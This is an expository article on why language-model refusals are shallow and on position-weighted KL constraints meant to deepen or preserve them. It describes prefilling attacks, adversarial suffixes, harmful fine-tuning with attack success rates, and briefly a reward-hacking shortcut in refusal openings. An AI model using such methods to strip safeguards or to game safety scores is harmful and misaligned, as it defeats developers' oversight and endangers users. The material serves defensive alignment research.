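# Token-selective and position-weighted constraints for deepening refusal in language models

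## What problem do these methods address?

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. In many models, though, the refusal depends on the first few words of the answer. If the answer opens with "Sure, here is", by chance or because an attacker put those words there, the model often carries on and gives the instructions. Token-selective and position-weighted constraints are changes to training that keep a model closer to a fixed earlier model at some points in an answer than at others. They are meant either to protect the refusals the model already has or to make it refuse even partway through an answer.

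### How a model writes an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a request $x$ it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is therefore a product:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the model, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for everything in the answer before it.

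In ordinary use, a model cannot change a token after generating it. Its computation also doesn't depend on who wrote the earlier tokens, so anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can type the first ten tokens of its answer, and the model will continue as if it had generated them itself.

### Training a model to refuse

The base model, which comes out of training on a very large body of text, predicts how text continues and has no settled habit of refusing. Developers usually begin to change that with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates good answers. For a harmful request the good answer is a refusal. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, write out the loss for this case, which in the notation above is

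$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $y$ is the refusal and $\theta$ the model's adjustable weights. Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of each token of the refusal. Every term in the sum starts from the earlier part of that same refusal, so the model gets practice in beginning a refusal and in continuing one. It gets no practice in breaking off a harmful answer.

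Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The SFT model writes pairs of answers to the same request, and people mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, then learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. If answer 1 scores two points higher, the predicted probability that people prefer it is about 88%. If people consistently prefer a refusal over a bomb recipe, refusals score higher. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write answers with high scores.

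A reward model only estimates human preferences, and it is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on. A language model trained to maximize the reward without constraint can drift into strange text that scores well but reads badly. RLHF therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model.

### Measuring and penalizing change

The charge uses KL divergence. At a single position, with $p$ for the trained model's distribution over the next token and $q$ for the reference model's,

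$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{v}p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, "Sorry" and "Sure". After a harmful request the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, while the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.2}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.8}\approx 1.35-0.21\approx 1.15$$

If the two models agreed exactly, the result would be zero. Now suppose that several tokens of a harmful answer are already on the page, and that at this later position the trained model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.25 against the reference model's 0.2. The divergence is about 0.007. Training has transformed the model's behaviour at the first position and hardly touched it at the later one, which is the pattern that the whole subject turns on. (The order of the two models matters, incidentally: swapping them in the first calculation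 gives 1.36.)

The usual objective of RLHF is expected reward minus a KL penalty:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

averaged over the requests in the training set. The number $\beta$ sets the price of change. At $\beta=0.1$, the shift from 0.2 to 0.9 in the example costs about 0.115 points of reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model near the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it keeps the answers varied, where the model might otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring ones.

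Although the formula compares whole answers, the penalty breaks up by position. The probability of an answer is a product over tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Every position has the same price. A position-weighted constraint replaces the single $\beta$ with a separate strength $\beta_t$ for each position $t$.

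A strong KL penalty can work for or against refusal, depending on which model serves as the reference. The reference is usually the SFT model, which *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes as the de facto standard. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, instead uses the base model for a theoretical analysis, and methods that protect a finished product use the aligned model, meaning the model after safety training. A penalty for moving away from the base model discourages refusals where that model would have complied, while a penalty for moving away from the aligned model discourages the loss of existing refusals.

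### Direct preference optimization

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the model itself:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

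The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the request, so it cancels when one compares two answers to the same request. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO). Let $s(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ measure how far training has lifted an answer above its probability under the reference model. Then

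$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)\,]\big)$$

In safety training, the preferred answer $y_w$ is a refusal and $y_l$ is a harmful answer. At the start of training the model equals the reference, so $s$ is 0 for both answers and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. Suppose training makes the refusal ten times as probable as under the reference model and the harmful answer a tenth as probable. With $\beta=0.1$, the term inside $\sigma$ is then 0.46 and the loss falls to about 0.49. This pair also has less influence on later updates, because its gradient is multiplied by a weight that shrinks as the model learns to rank the two answers correctly. The loss has no explicit KL term, but the constraint is still present through the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out.

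Only the probabilities of whole answers enter this loss. That leaves open where in the answer the change happens.

### The evidence for shallow refusals

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety alignment changes a model's behavior almost entirely in the first few tokens of its response. They call this shallow safety alignment and illustrate it with an extreme case, a model that gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0 but gives the rest a probability of 1 once that token is in place. The whole harmful answer then has a probability of 0, so the model appears perfectly safe, but it will produce the rest of the answer if someone supplies the first token.

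Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in work published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested two small open model families, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. The test set was HEx-PHI, which contains 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmful. The aligned models began nearly all their answers with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the aligned Gemma opened 96.7% with "I am unable".

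The team then gave those openings to the base models, which had never had safety training, and let them finish the answer.

| Opening supplied to the base model | Llama-2-7B base, harmful answers | Gemma-7B base, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
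| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |

Without any supplied opening, the aligned Llama model gave harmful answers in 0% of cases and the aligned Gemma model in 2.1%. Starting a base model's answer with a few words of refusal closes most of the gap between it and an aligned model, and longer openings work better than shorter ones. This is probably because people who write that they cannot do something don't usually go on to do it, and base models have learned that pattern. Safety training could therefore get nearly all of its effect by making the model begin its answer with such a phrase.

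To test whether training actually uses this shortcut, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo (one whose safeguards no longer worked) write harmful answers to the HEx-PHI instructions. They ran the aligned and base models over these answers and computed the KL divergence between the two at each position. In both model families, it was far higher at the first few tokens than later on. The KL penalty in training averages over answers that the model writes itself, whereas this measurement uses harmful answers that the aligned model would almost never begin.

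A large KL divergence also shows only that two models differ, not that one is safer, as Qi and colleagues stress. Their behavioural test is more informative. They supplied the first $k$ tokens of each harmful answer, let the aligned model continue, and counted harmful results. This is a prefilling attack, and the share of requests on which it works is its attack success rate (ASR). As $k$ grew, the ASR of the aligned models rose from near zero to over 50%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat it was 42.1% after five tokens, 51.5% after ten, 56.1% after twenty and 57.0% after forty. Most of the increase came from the first five tokens, and the ASR barely rose after twenty. Even at forty tokens, GPT-4 did not classify 43% of the continuations as harmful, so later refusal was weak in this model but perhaps not absent.

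Prefilling is the simplest way to exploit the weakness, and it did not always require having a copy of the model. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic offered a prefilling feature for Claude. Other attacks also get the model to start its answer without refusing. Some search for a string of odd characters that makes "Sure, here is" a likely opening when placed after the request. Others sample many answers under unusual settings until one does not begin with an apology.

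Fine-tuning is a different kind of threat because it changes the model itself. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, in batches of 64, raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions shifted most at the first few tokens of the answer. If refusal depends mainly on those tokens, a few updates that change the predictions there are enough to remove it.

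These findings are about models from 2023 and 2024, though some newer results point the same way. Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each paired with one refusal and one harmful answer, and measured the probability that base models gave to each next token of those answers. In both Llama-2-7B and the later Llama-3.1-8B, the probability rose sharply after the opening and stayed high for both kinds of answer, so the later model still had the pattern that makes the shortcut possible. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested chat models such as gemma-2-9b-it with much longer harmful prefixes, up to 2,500 tokens. Without an added defence, their refusal rates fell to near zero as the prefix grew.

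Some training methods don't produce this pattern. *FalseReject* (2025) found that a Qwen-2.5-7B model trained on the paper's data for reducing needless refusals kept a higher KL divergence from the base model at later positions than the official chat version. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports high, sustained divergence on safety data and very low divergence on general data for a method that trains models to reason about safety. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), whose models assess a request before committing to an answer, the divergence between the aligned and unaligned versions peaks around the point of decision instead of at the first token. All three papers measured their own training methods, so they show that other patterns are possible but give little evidence of how common they are. The pattern is harder for outsiders to check in the largest commercial models because the measurement also requires the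 base model, which companies seldom release.

### Three remedies and two aims

Researchers have tried three groups of remedies. Selective constraints vary in strength by position or token. For example, *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies a KL term only to the tokens most relevant to safety. Token-level preference objectives contrast a better answer with a worse one, as DPO does, but direct the training signal at individual tokens. Recovery training adds examples in which a refusal follows a harmful prefix, to train the model to refuse even after a harmful start.

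These methods have two separate aims, though people often describe both as making refusal "deeper". The first is to preserve refusal, so that a model that refuses today still refuses after a customer fine-tunes it on new data. Researchers can test this by fine-tuning the model and then asking it harmful questions in the ordinary way. The second is to deepen refusal, so that the model refuses at positions where it would currently continue a harmful answer. The test for this leaves the weights unchanged and supplies a harmful prefix.

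A method can succeed at either preserving or deepening refusal without succeeding at the other. Suppose an aligned model continues a harmful answer when given its first ten tokens. A constraint that made a fine-tuned copy match that model exactly at every position would preserve all its refusals, but the copy would still continue the harmful answer from the same ten tokens. Conversely, the model that Qi and colleagues trained on recovery examples resisted prefilling far better than before, yet remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data. Preserving refusal requires training to keep the model close to the aligned reference, above all at the first tokens, while deepening it requires training to change the model's current behavior at later tokens.

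The KL penalty limits reward overoptimization, in which training raises a learned score while the quality behind it stalls or falls. But it also discourages deeper refusal, because a base model would rarely refuse in the middle of a harmful answer and the penalty grows as the trained model departs from the base model. In the two-token example, raising the probability of "Sorry" from 0.2 to 0.9 adds 1.15 to the KL penalty at position thirty, the same as at position one. The penalty may partly explain why training leaves later tokens unchanged, although Young traces the problem mainly to a missing training signal at those positions. Weakening the penalty on later tokens would make it easier for the model to learn to recover. It would also loosen the constraint on everything else the model writes there, including the long body of harmless answers, where a flawed reward model has the most text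 to misjudge.

Some reward hacking already occurs. In the 2024 version of their paper, Qi and colleagues called the apologetic opening a possible "reward hacking scheme", since a model can get a good safety score with a few words without changing the rest of its behaviour.

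## Does the KL penalty make refusals shallow?

The KL penalty is probably not the main cause of shallow refusals, although it does discourage refusals that the base model would rarely give. The exact solution to the penalized objective includes deep refusal whenever the harm score rewards recovery strongly enough. Researchers have proposed three other explanations: training rarely reaches the positions where the model would have to recover, the harm score may not depend on what happens there, and the later tokens of a refusal are so predictable that training hardly changes them.

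### Training rarely reaches a harmful prefix

Qi and colleagues trace shallow refusals to the answers that models learn from. People who write answers for supervised fine-tuning don't naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In RLHF, the reward depends on answers the model writes itself. Once the model has learned to open with "I cannot", it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it almost never loses reward for continuing one. Qi and colleagues note a link to exploration in reinforcement learning, the problem of getting a learner to try actions it currently avoids, but don't formalize it.

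Suppose a base model opens its answer to a harmful request with "Sorry" 20% of the time and "Sure" 80% of the time. After "Sorry" it always refuses. After "Sure" it turns back and refuses in 1% of cases and otherwise gives the instructions. Out of 100,000 sampled answers, about 800 open with "Sure" and then turn back. If training cuts the share of "Sure" to 0.1% and the 1% rate stays the same, only about one answer in 100,000 does so, and training has almost no examples left from which to teach the model to turn back.

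*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) provides indirect support. It studies whether reinforcement learning leads models to exploit their training environment in harmful ways. In one environment, the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B learned to do this heavily, while safety-trained chat models of the same size did it little or not at all. The paper's explanation is that a model learning from its own outputs can reinforce only behaviour it already produces, and safety training makes the harmful behaviour too rare to pick up. This rarity protected the models in that experiment, but it also means that a safety-trained model seldom produces harmful prefixes during training and so gets little practice recovering from them.

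### Where in an answer the harm score changes

Young looks at the harm score itself. The analysis starts from an objective that training minimizes:

$$H(\theta)=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\text{Harm}(y)\big]+D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

$\text{Harm}(y)$ is a score between 0 and 1 for the whole answer, and $\lambda$ sets how much harm counts relative to the penalty. This is the RLHF objective with $-\text{Harm}(y)$ as the reward, the base model as the reference, and $\beta=1/\lambda$. A large $\lambda$ means a weak penalty. For example, $\lambda=10$ gives $\beta=0.1$.

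Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of an answer given its first $t$ tokens, if the model itself writes the rest. In the example, give an answer a score of 1 if it contains the instructions and 0 otherwise. Before the first token the expected harm is 0.792. It falls to 0 after "Sorry" and rises to 0.99 after "Sure". If the model then turns back, it drops to 0. The final score of any answer equals the starting value plus all these changes. At each position the possible changes average out to zero, because the previous value was already the average over what might come next. (Probability theorists call such a sequence a martingale.)

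Young calls the average squared change at position $t$ the harm information, $I_t$. Summed over all positions, it equals the total variance of the harm score. In the example, it is 0.157 at the first token and 0.008 at the later decision, so the first token accounts for about 95% of the total.

The gradient, which is the direction in which training moves the weights, divides up in a similar way:

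$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y)]=\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\text{Cov}_{y_t\mid y_{<t}}\big(h_t,\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The second quantity in the covariance is the change in weights that makes token $y_t$ more likely. The covariance is large, and training has a clear direction, when some next tokens lead to much more harm than others. It is zero when they all lead to the same expected harm. Changes in expected harm at other positions don't contribute to the term for position $t$, because the earlier ones are constant once the prefix is fixed and the later ones average to zero whichever token comes next.

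If the log-odds of refusing is the one adjustable number at each decision in the example, the covariance in the formula is $p(1-p)$ times the difference in expected harm, where $p$ is the probability of refusing. At the first token this gives $0.2\times0.8\times(0-0.99)$, or about $-0.158$. After "Sure" it gives $0.01\times0.99\times(0-1)=-0.0099$. The model writes "Sure" 80% of the time, so the later decision contributes $-0.0079$ to the gradient, a twentieth as much as the first token. When the share of "Sure" falls to 0.1%, its contribution shrinks to about $-0.00001$. The outer average over prefixes thus includes the effect that Qi and colleagues describe.

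If the scoring rule instead gives every answer opening with "Sure" a score of 1, even when a refusal follows, expected harm stays at 1 after "Sure" whatever the model writes next. A constant has no covariance with anything, so the later decision contributes nothing to the gradient. The harm horizon is the last position that can still affect the score, here the first token. Young proves that harm information is zero at every position after $k$ exactly when the first $k$ tokens determine the score, and that positions beyond the horizon then contribute nothing to the gradient of expected harm, so more training or a better optimizer can't create a gradient there.

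The exact theorem requires the score to ignore later tokens in every possible continuation, including those where the model apologizes and stops, because language models give every token at least a tiny probability. A score that improves even slightly after a recovery has a later horizon. For such cases, Young proves a weaker bound, under which the squared size of the gradient at position $t$ is at most $I_t$ times a constant that depends on how sensitive the model's predictions are to its weights. If harm information is a hundred times smaller at one position than at another, the bound on the gradient's size is ten times lower.

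In practice, the length of the horizon depends on the reward model, and Young lists this among the theory's limits. The theory takes the harm score as given, but developers estimate it from a finite set of human preferences. A learned score may itself have a short horizon because the training answers never included a recovery.

The actual harm of an answer can change late. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short piece of a harmful answer at a random point inside refusals by Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it. The attack succeeded more than 75% of the time, even though the models had sometimes already refused at length. The test counted a success if none of a list of refusal phrases appeared in the next 50 tokens, which is a crude measure of harm. An opening refusal seems to settle how harmful the answer will be only because, in ordinary training, models don't insert such passages into their own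 refusals.

### How far each position moves when the penalty is strong

Young also calculates that when $\lambda$ is small, meaning the penalty is strong, the KL divergence from the base model at position $t$ is of order $\lambda^2 I_t$. Close to the base model, harm falls in proportion to the change in the weights, while the penalty grows with the square of that change. The best change is therefore proportional to $\lambda$, and the resulting divergence is proportional to $\lambda^2$. Positions with no harm information keep the base model's distribution.

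This approximation is inaccurate when harm is weighted heavily. Under the rule that scores every "Sure" answer as 1, it predicts a first-token divergence of $0.08\lambda^2$. At $\lambda=0.5$, the prediction is 0.020, close to the true value of 0.024. At $\lambda=10$, the prediction is 8, but the true value is 1.61.

The result also uses a different divergence from the measurements it is meant to explain. Young's divergence averages over prefixes that the trained model writes itself, which for harmful requests are mostly refusals, whereas Qi and colleagues measured divergence along harmful answers from another model. The result fits the general shape of their curve but doesn't directly predict it.

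### Later refusal tokens are easy to predict

Lyu and colleagues have an explanation that needs no KL penalty at all. They analyse the plain SFT loss, which has no KL term, alongside DPO. Their central assumption is that the base model becomes nearly certain of each next token once an answer is under way. They call this autoregressive consistency. For any small number $\epsilon$ there is a position $t_c$ such that, for every later $t$,

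$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_{\le t})>1-\epsilon$$

They assume this both for the refusals and for the harmful answers in the training data.

A token that the model already predicts with high probability contributes little to training. In SFT, the gradient on the correct token's logit (the raw score that the network converts into a probability) has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. The gradient is 0.999 for a first token with a probability of 0.001, and 0.01 for a later one with a probability of 0.99. Training therefore acts mainly on the start of the refusal, and the model can finish the sentence with what it learned before safety training. Lyu and colleagues prove that the contribution of each late token shrinks with $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, for both SFT and DPO. Their theorem requires a smaller learning rate for more training steps, so the result holds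 over many steps only if the weights don't move far in total.

Their measurements support the assumption only loosely. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token settled at around 0.5, far from near-certainty. This implies an average gradient of 0.5 on the correct token's logit, which is half the maximum. At $\epsilon=0.5$, their bound on how strongly the predictions respond to the logits also becomes useless, since it allows any distribution. They call the result a "soft" version of the assumption and argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings would do equally well.

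The gradient might still be small for a better reason. Averaged over the training data, the SFT gradient on a token's logit is the difference between how often that token occurs in the data and the probability the model assigns it. Suppose half the training refusals continue "I cannot" with "fulfill" and half with "help", and the base model predicts the same split. Each example pushes the model toward one of the two words, but the pushes cancel, so the average gradient is zero even though the model gives each word only a 50% probability. The size of the gradient therefore depends on whether base models already continue refusals the way the training refusals do, and we can't tell that from an average next-token probability.

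In the closest direct measurement, Qi and colleagues recorded gradients while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers. Both the loss and the gradient were much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. This training removed refusals rather than teaching them, so the result confirms the pattern only for the reverse process.

Predictability accounts for the small changes that SFT makes late in a refusal, but it explains little about how models behave after a harmful prefix. It matters more there that ordinary SFT doesn't train on refusals that follow such prefixes. If it did, the gradients would be large, since a base model gives "I cannot" a very low probability in the middle of a recipe.

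DPO differs because its rejected answers do expose the model to harmful prefixes. Training lowers the probability of the harmful tokens in those answers, but the gradients are again small if the model predicts the tokens with near-certainty. Making one harmful token less likely also doesn't by itself make a refusal more likely, since the probability can shift to another harmful wording.

### What the exact optimum looks like

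Refusals could be shallow because the best solution to the objective is itself shallow, or because training never reaches that solution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) separate these two kinds of failure in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. On their account, the objective defines a target distribution over answers, and training is an attempt to approximate it. The base model is a prior belief about which answers to give, and the reward is evidence that updates it.

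For the harm objective, the target is the exact solution that underlies DPO, with $-\text{Harm}(y)$ as the reward:

$$P^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda\,\text{Harm}(y)}$$

where $Z$ is the rescaling factor. To check this, substitute $P^*$ into the objective and collect terms:

$$H(\theta)=D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,P^*)-\log Z$$

The model can't affect $Z$, and a KL divergence is zero only when two distributions are equal. The single best model is therefore $P^*$.

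To see what this model does partway through an answer, one needs its next-token probabilities. Let $V(y_{\le t})$ be the average of $e^{-\lambda\,\text{Harm}(y)}$ over all the ways the base model might finish an answer that starts with $y_{\le t}$. Adding up $P^*$ over those answers gives the base model's probability of the prefix times $V(y_{\le t})/Z$. Dividing by the same expression for the prefix that is one token shorter leaves

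$$P^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\frac{V(y_{\le t})}{V(y_{<t})}$$

The best model thus raises the probability of tokens from which the base model has a good chance of reaching a harmless ending. (Young's appendix has a simpler formula with expected harm in the exponent. It agrees with this one if the token settles the score, but otherwise leaves out the KL cost of changes at later positions.)

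If a prefix has already fixed the harm score, $V$ is the same for every next token, the ratio is 1, and the best model behaves exactly like the base model from there on. This confirms Young's conclusion for a score with a short horizon, and it holds for any $\lambda$. But if recovery can still lower the score from 1 to 0, the result is very different. Suppose the base model would recover 1% of the time after a harmful prefix. At $\lambda=10$, the best model recovers with probability

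$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\,e^{-10}}\approx0.996$$

This calculation includes the full KL penalty. The change at that prefix adds a penalty of about 4.6 but reduces the harm term by about 9.9.

The result depends on how often the base model recovers and on how much harm counts:

| Base model's chance of recovery | Best model, $\lambda=2$ | Best model, $\lambda=5$ | Best model, $\lambda=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
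| 10% | 45% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 13% | 96% |
| 0.0001% | under 0.001% | 0.01% | 2% |

A strong penalty can therefore keep refusals shallow, especially after long harmful prefixes, where a base model would rarely switch to refusing. The effect of training is also weaker when switching earns only partial credit. If it lowers the harm score only from 1 to 0.6, because the answer has already given away something dangerous, the chance of switching rises from 1% to 36% at $\lambda=10$, instead of to 99.6%. Young's general claim that standard objectives can't produce deep alignment thus holds only if the harm score has a short horizon.

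The rarity of the harmful prefix, which Qi and colleagues point to, does not affect which model is best. It reduces the prefix's contributions to the expected harm and the KL penalty by the same proportion, so the balance between them stays the same. Rarity does make training push less strongly toward that model, and in the running example the push is very weak.

At $\lambda=10$, the objective is 7.92 for the unchanged base model. If training changes only the first token and leaves the model's behaviour after "Sure" as it was, the lowest value it can reach is 1.61. The overall best model, which also recovers 99.6% of the time after "Sure", reaches 1.57. Deep refusal accounts for about 0.6% of the total improvement, so a training run can get close to the optimum without learning deep refusal at all.

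The figures depend on the base model refusing at the first token fairly often. The 20% in the example is roughly realistic, since the base models that Qi and colleagues tested gave harmless answers to 15% to 31% of harmful requests. If the base model opened with "Sorry" only 1% of the time, refusing at the start would incur a much larger KL penalty, and later recovery would be more valuable.

Removing the penalty would not help because, as Korbak and colleagues point out, the objective would then reward only the highest-scoring answers. In the example, every model that always opens with "Sorry" would be equally good, including one that would give full instructions after "Sure". Without the penalty, a trained model would never write such prefixes, and the objective would not favour any particular behaviour after them.

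### How the explanations compare with measurements

Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat without a KL penalty on 256 harmful requests with ordinary refusals, mixed with harmless instructions to preserve its other behaviour. They designed this run as a baseline for their own training method. Afterwards, harmful prefixes of 25 tokens still produced an attack success rate of 75%, and prefixes of 100 tokens produced 84%. When they put a harmful prefix before the same refusals in training, again without a KL penalty, the rates were 4% and 21%. Training without a penalty therefore wasn't enough to deepen refusals. The experiment doesn't show how a penalty shapes refusals in the first place, because the model had already been through Meta's safety training.

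Other work suggests that the score matters too. In *ShallowDefend*, the divergence between the aligned and unaligned versions shrinks once the model has decided whether to answer. Young's theory predicts roughly this if that decision determines the harm. However, both versions stay far from the base model throughout the answer, so late tokens don't always remain close to it.

*SAVeR²* trains reasoning models with rewards that cover the whole response. A grading model checks whether the reasoning assesses the danger, whether both the reasoning and the answer are free of harmful content, whether they agree, and whether the answer is useful. A harmful passage anywhere can lower the score, so in Young's terms the harm horizon extends to the end of the response. The method also begins with supervised training on structured safety reasoning, so any effect on later tokens could come from that training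 rather than from the rewards.

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues measured the divergence between aligned and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B. It fell from about 1.8 at the first tokens to about 0.5 by the twentieth, so alignment had changed the model's predictions for later tokens too, though by less. Young's main theorem on KL by position doesn't account for such changes beyond the harm horizon, because it treats each position as having its own adjustable weights. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, uses the same weights at every position, so training the first token also alters predictions for the rest.

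In an appendix, Young considers shared weights, which let late positions move away from the base model, and proves that beyond the horizon such changes have no correlation with the harm score. This follows almost directly from the definition, since the score can no longer change there. A late refusal could still be useful to the person reading the answer. Young also predicts from the argument that, after a harmful prefix, an aligned model should differ from its base model without being noticeably more likely to recover. The paper contains no experiments, and testing this prediction would require recovery rates for both models on the same prefixes.

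One result from Bach and colleagues casts some doubt on the prediction. They identified tokens that the base model prefers more strongly than the aligned model does, and lowered their scores during generation in proportion to the difference. This exaggerates the changes made by safety training. With harmful prefixes of four tokens, the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. If the changes after the prefix were unrelated to refusal, exaggerating them should not have brought refusals back. But four tokens is a short prefix, and the model may still have been within the range where safety training acts directly. The intervention also raised the KL divergence from the base model to between 6 and 10, while most scores on standard capability tests changed by only a point or two.

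Bach and colleagues argue that refusals are shallow because early tokens receive stronger gradients, since these tokens depend on less preceding text and influence every later prediction. The second reason is plausible, but the first is less so because a transformer processes the token at position 30 through the same number of layers as the token at position 1. Their divergence measurements show where the two models differ, but not how large the gradients were during training.

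The same paper contains a complication for every account based on harm. The number of tokens that the base model preferred more strongly fell over the course of the answer for harmful requests, from about 45 to 35, but also for harmless ones, from 30 to 25. A harm score can't explain a pattern in harmless answers. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words. Some of the concentration at the start may therefore come from general training in how a chat assistant begins its replies. (For this comparison the team paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a chat model from the earlier Llama 3 release, so some of the differences may have nothing to do with safety training.)

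Young acknowledges several other gaps. The theory covers one request at a time, and a model might refuse deeply on familiar requests but not on new ones. It also covers only single answers, although in a conversation a model can comply in one turn and refuse in the next. It works with individual tokens, but an answer's harmful meaning might be fixed long before it shows in the wording. The results on KL by position describe only where training would settle, and a real training run might not get there.

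### What loosening the penalty can achieve

These results limit what a developer can expect from weakening the KL penalty at later positions. In the running example with $\lambda=10$, suppose a developer removes the penalty on the decision after "Sure" but keeps it on the first token. If the score is already fixed at 1 once the answer opens with "Sure", the objective no longer depends on the later decision. The penalty had favoured the base model's recovery rate of 1%. Without it, the objective favours no particular rate, so any change would be a side effect of training at other positions.

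If the score does give credit for recovery, removing the penalty after "Sure" changes the optimum. The best model would then always switch to refusing after "Sure", since doing so would incur no penalty. It would also still open with "Sure" 80% of the time, as the base model does, because that opening would no longer lead to harm and refusing at the first token would still be penalized. Training would have moved the refusal later without adding a second safeguard, so it is important that training also protects the early refusal.

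Even then, a real training run might change very little. If a model opens with "Sure" only 0.1% of the time, its gradient at the later decision is about 16,000 times smaller than the first-token gradient was before training. Removing the penalty doesn't make that gradient larger. Loosening the penalty might also change little when the reference is an aligned model that doesn't recover, because the model being trained gets more freedom to learn recovery but no examples of it.

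Weakening the KL penalty on later tokens can therefore help only if training also includes harmful prefixes and rewards the model for refusing after them. When Qi and colleagues added examples of this kind, the model's divergence from the base model at later tokens rose sharply. Their training objective had no KL penalty, so loosening one could not have caused the rise.

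## What does a tight constraint on the first tokens protect?

A tight constraint on the first few tokens protects a model's existing refusals during fine-tuning on new data. Qi and colleagues proposed the best-known version, reasoning that if safety depends so heavily on the opening of an answer, keeping the opening from changing much might be enough to preserve it. In their experiments, this stopped most attacks. Later tests on other models found weaker protection, and the method does not help a model refuse later in an answer.

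The constraint suits a company that lets customers fine-tune its model on their own data through its service, because the company still chooses the training loss. Someone who has a copy of the weights can train with the standard loss instead, so the method can't protect models that anyone can download.

### How the loss slows training

At each position in a training answer, the loss compares two probabilities for the next token in the data: the one from the model in training and the one from the aligned model it started as. Call their ratio $\rho_t$:

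$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The loss is then

$$L(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\sum_t\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\big(\beta_t\log\rho_t\big)$$

The log-ratio is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive when fine-tuning has made the token more likely. Because the sigmoid $\sigma$ levels off near 1, once a token is much more likely than under the aligned model, raising its probability further barely changes the objective. The constraint strength $\beta_t$ determines how soon that happens.

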